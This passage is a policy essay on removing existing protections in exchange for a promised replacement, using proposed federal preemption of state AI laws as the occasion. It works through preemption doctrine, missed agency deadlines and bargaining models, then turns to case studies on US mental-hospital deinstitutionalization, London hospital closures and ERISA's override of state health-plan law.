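# Removing existing protections in exchange for promised AI regulation

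## How the exchange works and why the order of steps matters

Legislators sometimes repeal, freeze or override existing rules because they expect a better rule, usually a national one, to replace them. Examples in the United States range from the closing of state mental hospitals, which community centers were to replace, to the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). A House draft of June 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

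A legislature can remove a rule with one vote, but replacing it may take another statute, followed by agency rulemaking, funding, staffing and a round of lawsuits. The regulatory gap is the period or subject area in which the old rule no longer applies and no new rule does yet. The default is the law that applies if the promised replacement never comes. Legislators determine both the gap and the default when they choose the order of the steps, often without debating either.

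### How the states and Congress share power

Each state has a general authority, independent of Congress, to govern matters that include health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court calls this the police power. Congress, by contrast, may act only under the powers that the Constitution gives it. State and federal powers overlap across much of the economy. When state and federal laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and the federal law overrides the state law, which lawyers call preemption.

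Congress's own research staff set out the kinds of preemption in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023):

- Express preemption: Congress writes the override into the statute. The federal meat-inspection law bars state slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.
- Field preemption: courts infer that Congress meant federal law to have a whole subject to itself, as with the safety of nuclear plants.
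- Conflict preemption: state law clashes with federal law. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical, a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil would defeat a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent.

Conflict preemption also covers state law that stands in the way of a federal purpose. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a lawsuit claiming Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. The Department of Transportation had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict for the plaintiffs would have taken that choice away.

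Congress can protect state law with a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a federal law leaves alone. The statute in the airbag case had one that preserved liability under common law, which is law made by judges. The Court held that the clause kept common-law suits outside the statute's express override but still found them preempted by implication. A savings clause therefore gives good but incomplete protection, and its strength depends heavily on its wording. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly.

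### Floors, ceilings and dates

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The Clean Air Act's national air-quality standards work this way, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* cites California and Connecticut as states with stricter standards. A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. The meat-inspection clause is both a floor and a ceiling. Buzbee (2009) notes that ceilings have been far less common than floors.

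Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that federal floors and federal ceilings differ in more than direction. Under a floor, a state legislature or a jury can still correct a federal standard that turns out too weak. Under a ceiling, one institution decides for everyone, and nobody else can act if it had poor information, was captured by the regulated industry, or never updates the rule. Free-market advocates answer that a single decision is an advantage because a manufacturer can plan around one known rule. Both points are fair, but only a ceiling can open a regulatory gap during the exchange. Under a floor, stricter state rules stay in force however long the federal rule takes.

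The gap is widest when federal law forbids state rules and puts nothing in their place. Nash (2010) named this outcome in *Null Preemption* and used car exhaust as the leading case. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. The EPA argued that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did. The agency then refused the states a waiver and did not begin preparing its own rule until two years later, under a new administration. This unregulated period came about without anyone in Congress voting for it, because the bar on the states was already in force and the federal standard depended on an agency's choice.

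Dates matter as much as scope. A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing a kind of law for a set time, such as the three-year bar in the House AI draft. A sunset is a date on which a provision ends unless Congress renews it. The same draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A sunset can help either side, because if Congress does nothing, it can end a protection or end an override of state law and return power to the states.

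Congress can impose a new duty in the statute itself or order an agency to write a rule. A duty in the statute, such as the requirement that noncitizens carry a registration document, binds people from the day the law takes effect. When Congress orders a rule, companies have nothing to obey until the agency has published a draft, taken public comments and issued a final version. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and gave the Coast Guard a year to issue standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in oil tanks. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, puts the usual time from draft to final rule at 500 to 600 days, not counting the time spent preparing the draft. If Congress sets no deadline, the law requires only that the agency act "within a reasonable time", as the Congressional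 Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. A bill that overrides state law on signature and leaves the federal duty to a later rulemaking therefore creates a period, starting the day it is signed, when companies are bound by neither.

### Why anyone would accept the exchange

The most common argument for federal preemption is that it replaces many rules with one. A company that sells nationwide may face overlapping and sometimes contradictory state requirements, and it has to pay to track and meet them all. Supporters also argue that a federal agency can hire specialists with more expertise than a small state, a county or a jury has. Opponents value the chance to try different rules in different places, voters' greater control over state governments, and injury lawsuits, which catch harms that no regulator foresaw.

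The most careful case for overriding state rules without adopting a federal one rests on costs that cross state borders. Nash begins with the standard test, under which a government should regulate if the benefits exceed the costs. If federal officials find that they do not, that is a reason to have no federal rule, but it does not follow that states should have none either. A state may weigh the same risks differently or prefer more caution, and overriding its choice reduces self-government. Overriding a state rule can still be justified if the rule puts substantial costs on people in other states, who have no vote there. Nash thinks such cases exist but are few.

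Uniformity and expertise are reasons for having one federal rule, but they are much weaker reasons for having no rule in the meantime, because an agency's specialists protect nobody until the agency acts. Supporters of immediate removal also have to argue either that the state rules now do more harm than good or that Congress will never pass the federal rule unless the state rules are removed first.

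### Why the promise is weak

Whoever makes the promise usually cannot bind the people who would have to keep it. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) cites the constitutional principle that one legislature may not bind its successors, which the Supreme Court treats as an axiom. Voters elect the whole House every two years. A Congress that repeals state protections can promise to pass a national standard later, but the next Congress has no obligation to pass one.

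A single statute that repeals the old rule and orders an agency to write the new one by a fixed date does not ensure that the new rule arrives on time, because agencies miss such deadlines about half the time. Atherley searched the government's published regulatory agenda for deadlines between 1995 and 2014, found more than 1,400 that agencies had missed, and put the rate of compliance between 46 and 51 percent. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites an average overrun of 386 days, and 508 days for the more significant actions. Some delays are much longer. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) recounts that Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which sets standards for identity documents, in 2005, and that federal agencies put off enforcing it until May 2025, some 17 years after the first compliance date.

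The EPA missed its deadline on 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required, but government auditors found that it had eventually completed most of them. Regulators did worse after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 rules within a year of its passage in 2010, and by May 2023 agencies had written 224. Congress was partly to blame because it had set deadlines that several regulators considered impossible.

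Deadlines are also hard to enforce. By Atherley's count, agencies meet nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that judges set, but a judge can set one only if somebody has the right to sue. In practice Congress does not have that right, so its remedy is to pass another law. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly.

Congress has a stronger tool, the hammer clause, which imposes a set rule automatically if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984, for example, Congress banned landfill disposal of certain hazardous wastes unless the EPA wrote rules on when it was safe. But Wu points out that Congress often hands a subject to an agency because it could not agree on the rules itself, and a hammer clause requires it to agree on at least a crude version.

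The third weakness is that overriding state laws first removes one of the main reasons businesses want a federal law. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, argues that Congress tends to avoid contentious subjects, and that state politicians push it to act by regulating companies, which then go to Washington for relief. In the 1960s, after a few states had adopted emission standards, car manufacturers dropped their opposition to federal ones and asked only that these preempt anything stricter. Companies that already have relief from state laws no longer have that reason to go to Congress. They would still gain something from a federal rule, perhaps public trust or protection from lawsuits, and Nash grants that large companies generally care more about uniformity than about escaping regulation. But overriding state laws without setting a federal standard already gives them uniformity, and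 is cheaper to comply with.

### The default as a bargaining position

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled how the fallback shapes what people will agree to. In their model, a local official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and may put one proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback level already set by law. The voters can choose only between the proposal and the fallback, so they cannot hold out for the budget they would like best.

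A voter in the middle of the electorate who wants a budget of 100, and dislikes a shortfall exactly as much as an excess, will accept anything up to 120 if the fallback is 80. If the fallback is 40, the limit rises to 160, and if it is zero, to 200. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that as long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get approved and may raise it. They concluded that most voters can be better off when officials are allowed to levy some tax without asking them, because a school with a guaranteed minimum budget cannot threaten to close.

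The same logic applies to the strictness of a rule, except that the proposer now wants as little as possible. Suppose the deciding legislator wants a strictness of 100 and existing state laws provide 80. That legislator will refuse any federal bill weaker than 80. If the state laws are repealed first, the fallback is zero, so a bill with a strictness of 10 is an improvement and passes. A proposer who would rather have no rule at all can then decline to bring a bill.

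Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, a single proposer and perfect knowledge of what the voters want. Congress has rival proposers, repeated rounds of bargaining and deals that span several subjects, so their result holds less strictly there. A scandal between the removal of the old rule and the vote on a new one could also raise the pressure for a strict law. Still, people who give up the existing rule before negotiating its replacement bargain from a weaker position.

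### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any actual law. Suppose the old rule is worth 1 a year to the public and the new one 2 a year, over a period of 10 years. The new rule takes effect after 3 years with probability *p*, and otherwise never does.

| Design | Total if the new rule arrives | Total if it never does | Expected total | Better than keeping the old rule if |
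|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule, seek no new one | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Repeal now | 14 | 0 | 14*p* | *p* exceeds 0.71 |
| Freeze for 3 years; old rule returns if nothing comes | 14 | 7 | 7 + 7*p* | *p* exceeds 0.43 |
| Keep the old rule until the new one is in force | 17 | 10 | 10 + 7*p* | *p* is above zero |

Repeal gives nothing for 3 years and then, if the new rule comes, 2 a year for 7 years, for a total of 14. The freeze also gives nothing for the first 3 years, but the old rule can return for the remaining 7. Keeping the old rule until the new one is in force gives 3 in the first 3 years and 14 afterward. This is never worse than the status quo, because the old rule still gives 10 if the new one never comes.

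Delay alone can erase the benefit of repeal. If the new rule arrives after 4 years, an overrun close to the average that Wu cites, repeal yields 12*p* and beats the old rule only if *p* is above 0.83. If it arrives after 5 years, repeal yields 10*p* and cannot beat the old rule even if the replacement is certain.

The example leaves out the cost of differing state rules, which is the main reason for the exchange. If those differences cost 0.4 a year while the old rules last, the rules are worth a net 0.6 a year. Keeping them now yields 6, so repeal is better only if *p* exceeds 0.43, and the freeze only if *p* exceeds 0.18. Keeping the old rules until the new one is in force yields 6 + 9.8*p*, which is still better than either. The ranking reverses only if the differences cost more than the state rules are worth, and repeal is then justified even if no new regulation follows.

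The example also assumes that *p* is the same under every design, which is surely wrong. On Hills's account, *p* should be highest where the old rules stay in force, because companies keep paying for the patchwork until a federal rule relieves them of it. A freeze lifts that pressure for most of its 3 years, and the pressure returns as the end date approaches unless companies can persuade Congress to extend the freeze. Supporters of repeal can argue the opposite, that defenders of strict state laws will never compromise while they still have them. If the supporters are right and repeal makes the new rule certain, repeal is worth 14, and keeping the old rule in the meantime is worth as much only if the new rule still has at least a 57 percent chance of passing. If repeal raises the chance only to 80 percent, the break-even chance falls to 17 percent.

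## State mental hospitals and the community centers that were not built

American public mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955, their peak. Over the next two decades the states kept new patients for much less time and moved many long-term patients elsewhere, and the number in hospital fell by more than half. This change came to be called deinstitutionalization. Federal officials promised that community mental health centers would take over the care, and estimated that the country needed about 1,500. By 1977 the federal government had funded 650, in areas covering 43 percent of the population, according to Psychiatric News' *CMHCs' History Reflects Altered Vision*.

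States cut back their mental hospitals first, and the community centers meant to replace them opened late or were never built. This case did not involve repealing a regulation, but researchers have had decades to trace what happens when a replacement doesn't arrive on time.

### Kennedy's proposal

In 1955 Congress ordered a national study of mental health care. The Joint Commission on Mental Illness and Health, made up of 36 national organizations, carried it out and reported in 1961. It called for more research, more trained staff and a full range of services for mentally ill people. President John F. Kennedy drew on its findings when he wrote to Congress in February 1963.

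The hospitals were bad places to live. Kennedy (1963), in his *Special Message to the Congress on Mental Illness and Mental Retardation*, reported that nearly a fifth of the 279 state institutions were fire and health hazards. Almost half of their 530,000 patients lived in institutions of more than 3,000 people, and 45 percent of all patients had been hospitalized continuously for at least ten years. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce (1963), in its report on the *Mental Retardation Facilities and Community Mental Health Centers Construction Act of 1963*, found that states spent about $4.50 a day on each patient, while community general hospitals spent about $32. It counted fewer than 1,000 psychiatrists for more than half a million patients.

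Kennedy believed that new drugs had made long confinement unnecessary. He wrote that doctors could treat and release two out of three people with schizophrenia within six months, yet the average stay for schizophrenia was 11 years. He thought the country could cut the number of patients in custodial care by half or more "within a decade or two".

He asked Congress to pay 45 to 75 percent of the cost of building the centers and up to 75 percent of their first staff costs, with the staff money phased out in a little over four years. After that, he expected patients' fees, insurance, charities, and state and local governments to cover the cost. He wrote that long-range federal subsidies for running the centers were "neither necessary nor desirable". He conceded that the plan's success would depend largely on new arrangements for health insurance.

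Kennedy called it imperative to improve the state hospitals until the community centers were fully developed, and he requested $10 million for this. He also hoped that states would move money from the hospitals to the centers, but he proposed nothing that would make them do it.

### Money for buildings, then for staff

The Senate passed a bill with both construction and staffing grants. The House committee deleted the staffing grants and cut the whole package, which also covered intellectual disability and teacher training, from $850 million to $238 million. The committee argued that federal help should not lead Washington to take over a responsibility that had always belonged to the states, localities and the medical profession. It also wrote that the country had to choose between community services that would "ultimately replace these institutions" and a massive program to strengthen the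 hospitals. Congress funded a small version of the community services and did not attempt the hospital program.

Kennedy signed the Community Mental Health Act on October 31, 1963. At the signing he spoke of 1,500 centers and a hospital population cut in half, as Smith (2013) recounts in *Kennedy's vision for mental health never realized*. The act authorized $150 million for construction over three years, which would have come to $100,000 for each of 1,500 centers. It paid for buildings and left the staff to somebody else. Congress added staffing money in 1965, at President Lyndon Johnson's request, beginning with $73.5 million, according to National Affairs' *Whatever happened to "community mental health"?*

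The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Returning the Mentally Disabled to the Community* (GAO, 1977) that many people had left institutions before their communities had enough facilities and services for them. By July 1975 the government had awarded $1.2 billion to 603 centers, of which 507 were open. At that average of about $2 million a center, the full network would have cost about $3 billion.

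Federal staffing grants now ran for eight years, but in areas that were not poor they still fell from 75 percent of staff costs to 30 percent. GAO found that the declining support had led several communities to stay out of the program. The other payers Kennedy had counted on did not make up the difference. A later GAO review of the centers' finances found that state funding had risen significantly faster than costs in only 4 of 10 states. In fiscal 1977, at least half of the centers got less than 5 percent of their revenue from each of patients' fees, private insurance, Medicare and Medicaid.

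President Richard Nixon wanted to phase out federal support for the centers and leave local funders to pay for them. Congress refused, and in 1975 it added seven required services to the original five, while each center's federal money continued to shrink.

Kennedy's target for reducing the hospital population, by contrast, was met early. The hospitals had about 504,600 patients in 1963, and that number had fallen 57 percent by June 1974. GAO's figures for the five states it visited show how loosely this decline was connected to the building of community centers.

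| State | Hospital patients, 1963 | Hospital patients, 1974 | Decline | Centers funded through fiscal 1975 | Decline in patients per center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 8,100 | 5,000 | 38% | 10 | 310 |
| Massachusetts | 17,500 | 6,000 | 66% | 17 | 676 |
| Michigan | 20,100 | 6,000 | 70% | 21 | 671 |
| Nebraska | 3,700 | 600 | 84% | 7 | 443 |
| Oregon | 4,060 | 1,260 | 69% | 2 | 1,400 |

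The last column is a crude measure, because the centers also treated people who had never been in a state hospital. Still, Oregon reduced its hospital population by almost as many people as Maryland did, with a fifth as many centers.

### Who paid for a patient

Until the 1960s, states paid most of the cost of their mental hospitals. Congress then created several programs that would pay to support people only if they lived outside those hospitals.

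Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for poor people, began in 1965. Congress barred it from paying for adults under 65 in "institutions for mental diseases", which it later defined as facilities with more than 16 beds. Congress reasoned, as the House committee had in 1963, that the hospitals were the states' responsibility. But Medicaid did pay for nursing homes, and the federal government covers at least half of a state's Medicaid costs. In the first half of the 1970s, a public mental hospital cost about $31 a day per patient. Moving a patient to a nursing home that cost the same would have cut the state's share to $15.50 or less.

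Supplemental Security Income, which Congress passed in 1972, gave a monthly federal payment to elderly, blind and disabled people with little money. Residents of public institutions generally could not receive it, but discharged patients could, and they could use it to pay for a room in a boarding home. GAO found that the payments helped people return to their communities, but that some ended up in substandard housing or without support services. Federal law set no standards for group homes whose residents lived on these payments. Until Congress changed the rules in 1976, federal law also reduced or denied payments to residents of homes that public agencies ran or helped to maintain, which favored private operators.

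Neither program was meant to close hospitals. Grob (1994), in *Government and Mental Health Policy*, points to a general pattern behind such effects, in which the division of American government into levels often gives one level an incentive to shift responsibility to another. States saved money each time a patient moved to a setting that the federal government helped pay for, whether or not a community center was open nearby.

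### The act of 1980 and its repeal

By the late 1970s federal officials knew that the program had missed many of the people it was meant for. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission on mental health, and in October 1980 he signed the Mental Health Systems Act. Seventeen years after the first law on community centers, Congress acknowledged in the act's findings, now *42 USC 9401*, that chronically mentally ill people were among the groups that often lacked adequate services.

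In August 1981, ten months after the new act became law, Congress repealed most of it in a budget law under President Ronald Reagan. The budget law replaced the federal grants to centers with a smaller block grant that states could spend more freely. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, because a newly elected government undid the promise before most of the money had been paid out. The hospital beds were not restored, and the care available depended on what each state chose to fund.

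### What emptied the hospitals

The number of patients in state mental hospitals had already been falling by about 7,000 a year for eight years before Kennedy's 1963 act. Between 1963 and 1974 it fell by about 26,000 a year. The earlier decline does not fit the common account that the act emptied the hospitals and Congress then failed to pay for the community centers.

The usual explanation for the first decline is antipsychotic drugs, which came into wide use in the mid-1950s. Kennedy and the House committee both credited them with letting hospitals release patients sooner. The drugs made discharge possible for many people, but they were already in use during the slow years, so they cannot by themselves explain why the pace of decline later almost quadrupled.

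Several things changed after 1963, including the opening of the centers, so the timing alone does not show why state hospital populations fell. The sociologist William Gronfein compared the two federal programs in a 1985 study and found that Medicaid was much more closely associated with the decline than the centers were. GAO had earlier concluded, more cautiously, that in some cases drugs and programs such as Medicaid had done more to reduce hospital populations than the centers had. The centers had developed separately from the state hospitals, and expanding their services did not always reduce unnecessary admissions.

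Civil-rights lawsuits mattered too, but mostly later. By June 1975, more than 100 cases had been filed in 39 states and the District of Columbia, and by March 1976 courts had ordered at least 10 states to provide care in less restrictive settings. In June 1975, the Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* that a state could not merely keep in custody a person who was not dangerous and could live safely in freedom. By then the hospital population had fallen by more than half, so the rulings probably did more to keep states from reversing the discharges than to start them.

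This weakens the case against the 1963 act, because most of the discharges would probably have happened without it. It also makes the failure harder to prevent. The people who decided to discharge patients were responding to state budgets and, later, to judges, neither of which gave them a reason to wait for a center to open.

### What happened to the patients

Many former patients did well. GAO found people in decent housing in safe neighborhoods, with jobs or day programs, who had learned to live nearly normal lives. Others had moved to crowded or substandard homes, or received no service except medication. GAO traced 266 mentally ill people after their release but did not assess the quality of their care, so its report is better evidence about the services they received than about their health.

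Nursing homes were the largest destination for patients leaving state hospitals. A federal survey in April 1974 found 899,500 nursing home residents with mental disabilities, 48 percent more than in 1969. Most were senile, and many had never been in a state hospital, so the increase does not measure transfers. But about 200,000 had other mental illnesses, and GAO concluded that there were probably more mentally ill people in nursing homes than in public mental hospitals. It found a 98-bed home in Nebraska where 78 residents were mentally ill or intellectually disabled. Some homes were so large that patients had in effect moved from one institution to another.

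The best-known charge is that prisons replaced the hospitals. Lain argues in *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* that severely mentally ill patients left state hospitals and were eventually confined again in jails and prisons. In *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth*, Raphael and Stoll (2013) used census data going back to 1950 to estimate how many people who would once have been in mental hospitals were behind bars instead. They found no shift from hospitals to jails and prisons in any demographic group between 1950 and 1980. Between 1980 and 2000 they found a shift for both men and women, strongest among white men, and attributed 4 to 7 percent of the growth in incarceration in those years to deinstitutionalization.

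That is a small share of a very large increase, but it still represents many people. There is no sign that prisons were taking in patients during the years when the hospitals were losing them fastest. The later effect probably fell mainly on people who became ill after the beds had gone, whom no study of discharged patients would have followed. These figures are statistical estimates rather than counts of former patients in prison, because the census does not track individuals.

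The most favorable overall assessment is *Better But Not Well* (2006), by the economists Richard Frank and Sherry Glied. They reviewed half a century of evidence on treatment, income and living conditions and concluded that most people with mental illness were better off than their counterparts in the 1950s. They gave most of the credit to general programs, such as Medicaid, Medicare and disability payments, rather than to specialized mental health programs, and they noted that homelessness and jail remained serious problems for people with the most severe illnesses. Frank, Goldman and Hogan (2003) add in *Medicaid and Mental Health* that Medicaid widened access to care but also tilted public mental health care toward the people and services it covers.

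Programs that Congress had designed for other purposes did provide a replacement of a kind. They served people who qualified for benefits and could manage with a check and a clinic appointment, but worked less well for those who needed someone to organize their care, as the centers were meant to do. In a 1989 letter to the *New York Times*, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York pointed to mentally ill people living on the city's streets and wondered whether Kennedy would have signed the act had he foreseen them (Mechanic and Rochefort, 1990, *Deinstitutionalization*).

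### Two London hospitals that closed on a plan

In the 1980s the health authority for northeast London decided to close two large Victorian asylums, Friern and Claybury, over ten years. Julian Leff, a psychiatrist at Friern, saw a chance to evaluate the policy as it happened and obtained money from the health authority and later the Department of Health. His Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) started work in 1985, before most of the patients left.

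Unlike in the American case, when a long-stay patient left, a sum of money, known as a dowry, went with that person to help pay for care outside. The planners therefore did not have to rely on another government later redirecting its hospital budget. Nearly 80 percent of the patients moved to staffed houses, which averaged eight residents each.

Leff, Trieman and colleagues (2000), in *The TAPS Project*, reported on 670 patients who had been in hospital for more than a year and did not have dementia. TAPS assessed them before they left and again after five years in the community:

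- Four patients became homeless, or 0.6 percent, and none of them came from a staffed home.
- Neither the death rate nor the suicide rate rose.
- Eighteen patients committed 24 recorded criminal incidents. One was an attempted murder and three were sexual assaults.
- Psychiatric symptoms did not change overall, though patients gained everyday skills, and 84 percent wanted to stay where they were.
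- Thirty-eight percent returned to hospital at some point, and about 10 percent were there when the five years ended.

On average, community care cost about as much as hospital care, but costs rose steeply over time because the most able patients left first. Care in the first year outside cost £347 a week per patient for the first group and £819 for the eighth, at 1997–98 prices. For 72 patients whom staff considered too disturbed for ordinary homes, the authority opened four heavily staffed units at £1,158 a week per patient. After five years, 40 percent of these patients had moved to ordinary homes. A budget based on the first group's costs would have run out before it reached the patients who needed the most help.

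The hospital staff had been much more pessimistic. Leff (2017) recalls in *The most important things I have learnt in my career as a psychiatrist* that the nurses surveyed estimated that only a third of the remaining patients could live in the community. Friern nevertheless closed on time. Claybury closed late, after its senior psychiatrists went on strike for six months against the decision.

One part of the replacement failed because the planners had cut the number of beds for new emergency admissions. The service quickly ran into a crisis, and they had to reverse the cut. They had not allowed for discharged patients who would need to come back, and TAPS estimated that these patients needed 9 or 10 beds for every 100 people discharged. The planners also had not replaced the old hospital's rehabilitation wards, so some patients stayed for months in beds meant for emergencies. TAPS suspected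 that the health service had spent some of the savings from closure on things other than mental health.

TAPS's five-year results mostly compare patients with their own earlier condition rather than with patients who were not discharged, and its funders included the authority that was closing the hospitals. Other research supports its findings, but only weakly. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, a systematic review, found 18 studies of hospital closures in seven countries, in which most patients were stable after discharge. The studies were generally of low quality, and only one assigned patients at random. Researchers also tend to study well-organized closures, because they need a list of the patients to track them.

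The London results make it hard to argue that the American patients were simply too ill to live outside. TAPS followed the patients who remained at Friern and Claybury after decades of earlier discharges. On the day they left, they had a place to go and money to pay for it, which many American patients did not.

### The order of July 2025

Federal policy is now moving back toward institutional care. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), that called for moving homeless people into long-term institutions through civil commitment, in which a court can order treatment against a person's will. According to the order, 274,224 people were living on the streets on a single night, the highest number ever recorded.

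Trump directed the attorney general to seek to reverse court precedents and end court-supervised settlements that impede commitment. These are largely the protections that patients won in lawsuits since the 1970s. He also told federal agencies to consider, in awarding grants, favoring states and cities that enforce camping bans and commitment standards. He told the health secretary to ensure that federal funds for Certified Community Behavioral Health Clinics, a newer type of clinic that offers crisis care and other services, reduce homelessness. The order provided no new money for clinics or beds, made everything "subject to the availability of appropriations", and did not mention Medicaid's exclusion of large mental institutions.

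Here too, the removal of legal protections against confinement comes before the promised treatment places. The National Health Care for the Homeless Council, which represents clinics that serve homeless people, objected in *Impact of Civil Commitment Executive Order on the HCH Community* that the order's provisions were vague and conflicted with the administration's other stated goals. Supporters can reply that a right to be left alone does little for severely ill people living outdoors, and that states will build capacity only once the law lets them use it.

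By July 2026, states had acted on the policy by expanding involuntary treatment for homeless people, according to CBS News' *Trump's homelessness policy facilitates court-ordered treatment, overhauls federal funding*. The Department of Veterans Affairs denied that the push would include homeless veterans, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump is pushing to institutionalize homeless people. That may include veterans*. The quality of the new treatment places will depend on state budgets, as it did in the 1970s.

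### How far the comparison with regulation goes

State hospitals were not protections in the way a safety rule is, because they confined people, often for decades and often in dangerous buildings. Many patients were better off outside even without a community center nearby. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the old arrangement had negative value for these patients, so ending it made sense whether or not the replacement came.

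Different governments also controlled the closures and the promised centers. States closed the hospital beds for their own reasons. The 1963 act did not close any, and the federal government could not make the states wait for the centers it had promised. When Congress overrides state laws and promises a federal standard, it controls both steps and can make one depend on the other. This history is therefore weak evidence that such a promise will fail, but better evidence of how Congress treats a promise over time, because Congress itself decided on the 1963 cut, the shrinking grants and the 1981 repeal.

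A federal AI standard, if adopted, would be more durable than the community centers were. A center needs funding every year, and its services end when the funding stops, whereas a final rule stays in effect until someone repeals it. The rule does little, however, if nobody enforces it.

Preemption, however, would leave states with fewer options if the promised regulation never came. Throughout the decades of deinstitutionalization, states kept the legal power to reopen wards, build their own clinics or raise standards in boarding homes, but lacked the money or the will to spend it. A state whose law Congress has overridden may have the money and the will but not the legal power to act.

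## Employee health plans after the 1974 pension law

In the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), Congress overrode state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans and wrote the federal replacement in the same statute. These plans include nearly every health plan that a private employer or a union sponsors. The replacement was thorough for pensions, but for decades federal law had few rules about what health plans must cover.

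Kilberg and Heron (1979), in *The Preemption of State Law Under ERISA*, describe how the law regulated pension plans more heavily than health plans. Pension plans had to meet federal standards on who could join, when a worker gained a permanent right to benefits and how much money the employer set aside. The law in effect required only that health plans report on themselves to the government and to their members, and that the people running them meet a fiduciary duty to act in the members' interest. An employer could decide which illnesses to cover, or offer no health plan at all.

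Workers lost little existing protection when ERISA's override of state law took effect on January 1, 1975. Conison, in *ERISA and the Language of Preemption*, found that state law before ERISA was mostly ordinary contract and trust law, which gave plan members few rights. States also had insurance regulation and a few disclosure statutes. The larger loss was the states' power to write better rules later, when insurers began reviewing doctors' decisions. Employer plans now cover almost 157 million people under 65, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* by KFF, a health policy research organization.

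### A clause rewritten in conference

The House and Senate had each passed a narrower override, aimed mainly at state laws on subjects that the federal act regulated. The conference committee that merged the two bills extended it to any state law that may "now or hereafter relate to any employee benefit plan". The act could therefore override a state law even if no federal rule dealt with the same subject.

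In *That Preemption Language*, William Kilberg, then the Labor Department's chief lawyer, recalls sitting behind Senator Jacob Javits of New York, one of ERISA's principal authors, when the general counsel of the Laborers' International Union handed Javits the new preemption wording. Javits passed it back to Kilberg and asked for his opinion. Kilberg read it twice and whispered, "I'm not sure what it means." Javits stared at him for a moment and turned back to the table.

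Employers and unions both wanted to keep states from regulating benefit plans. Wooten (2006), in *A Legislative and Political History of ERISA Preemption, Part 1*, recounts that employers and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, opposed comprehensive pension reform until states threatened to do so. Representative John Erlenborn later said that the fear of 50 different regulators had led many employers to want a federal law. Hills describes the same sequence with car manufacturers. Unlike the car manufacturers, employers got their override of state law for health plans at once, so they had no reason to ask Congress for health rules afterward.

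One of the threats came from Missouri, where a court ruled that Monsanto was running an unlicensed insurance company because it paid its workers' medical claims itself. The penalties totaled $185 million. The state supreme court reversed the ruling, but only after ERISA had passed. In February 1974 Representative John Dent added a clause to stop states from regulating such plans as insurers. Wooten (2014), in *A Legislative and Political History of ERISA Preemption, Part 4*, concludes that doubts about whether Dent's clause would work were probably a major reason for the sweeping wording that followed. Conison, however, argues that the Missouri case explains the specific exemption but not the breadth of the general clause. The committee did not explain the broad wording.

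Javits defended the broad wording to the Senate by saying that the narrower wording raised the possibility of "endless litigation" over which state laws survived. The broad wording also led to extensive litigation. In December 1992, Justice John Paul Stevens complained that a legal database already held more than 2,800 cases on ERISA preemption.

### The study that never arrived

Congress knew that overriding state law was an experiment. ERISA created a Joint Pension Task Force within Congress and gave it 24 months to study, among other things, the "effects and desirability" of the override. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) still included the order. The conferees expected the task force to consult state insurance officials, and Javits told the Senate that Congress could change the policy if it blocked essential legislation.

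According to the Department of Labor's *Opinion 76-56* (1976), a letter written that January, the task force had started a study of public employees' pensions, due that September. But Conison writes that it never submitted a report on preemption, and Irish and Cohen, in *ERISA Preemption* (1985), saw no sign by then that a comprehensive study was likely. The *ERISA Oversight Report of the Pension Task Force* (1977) came from a different body with a similar name, the Pension Task Force of a House subcommittee.

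The nearest thing to a review was a passage in a House committee's activity report. The committee concluded that the general policy "should not be disturbed", though it could find only one court decision that directly explored the clause's scope. Hearings in 1977 and 1978 brought demands for both broader and narrower rules. In 1979 Javits and Senator Harrison Williams introduced a bill that would have allowed certain pioneering state laws and blocked others, but it had too little support to pass.

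Congress later made two exceptions to the federal preemption of state law, exempting Hawaii's requirement that employers provide health coverage and letting state courts divide pensions in a divorce. No other state has won an exemption like Hawaii's. Preemption stayed in force whether or not the task force met its deadline, so supporters of preemption lost nothing if the deadline was missed.

### Insured plans and self-funded plans

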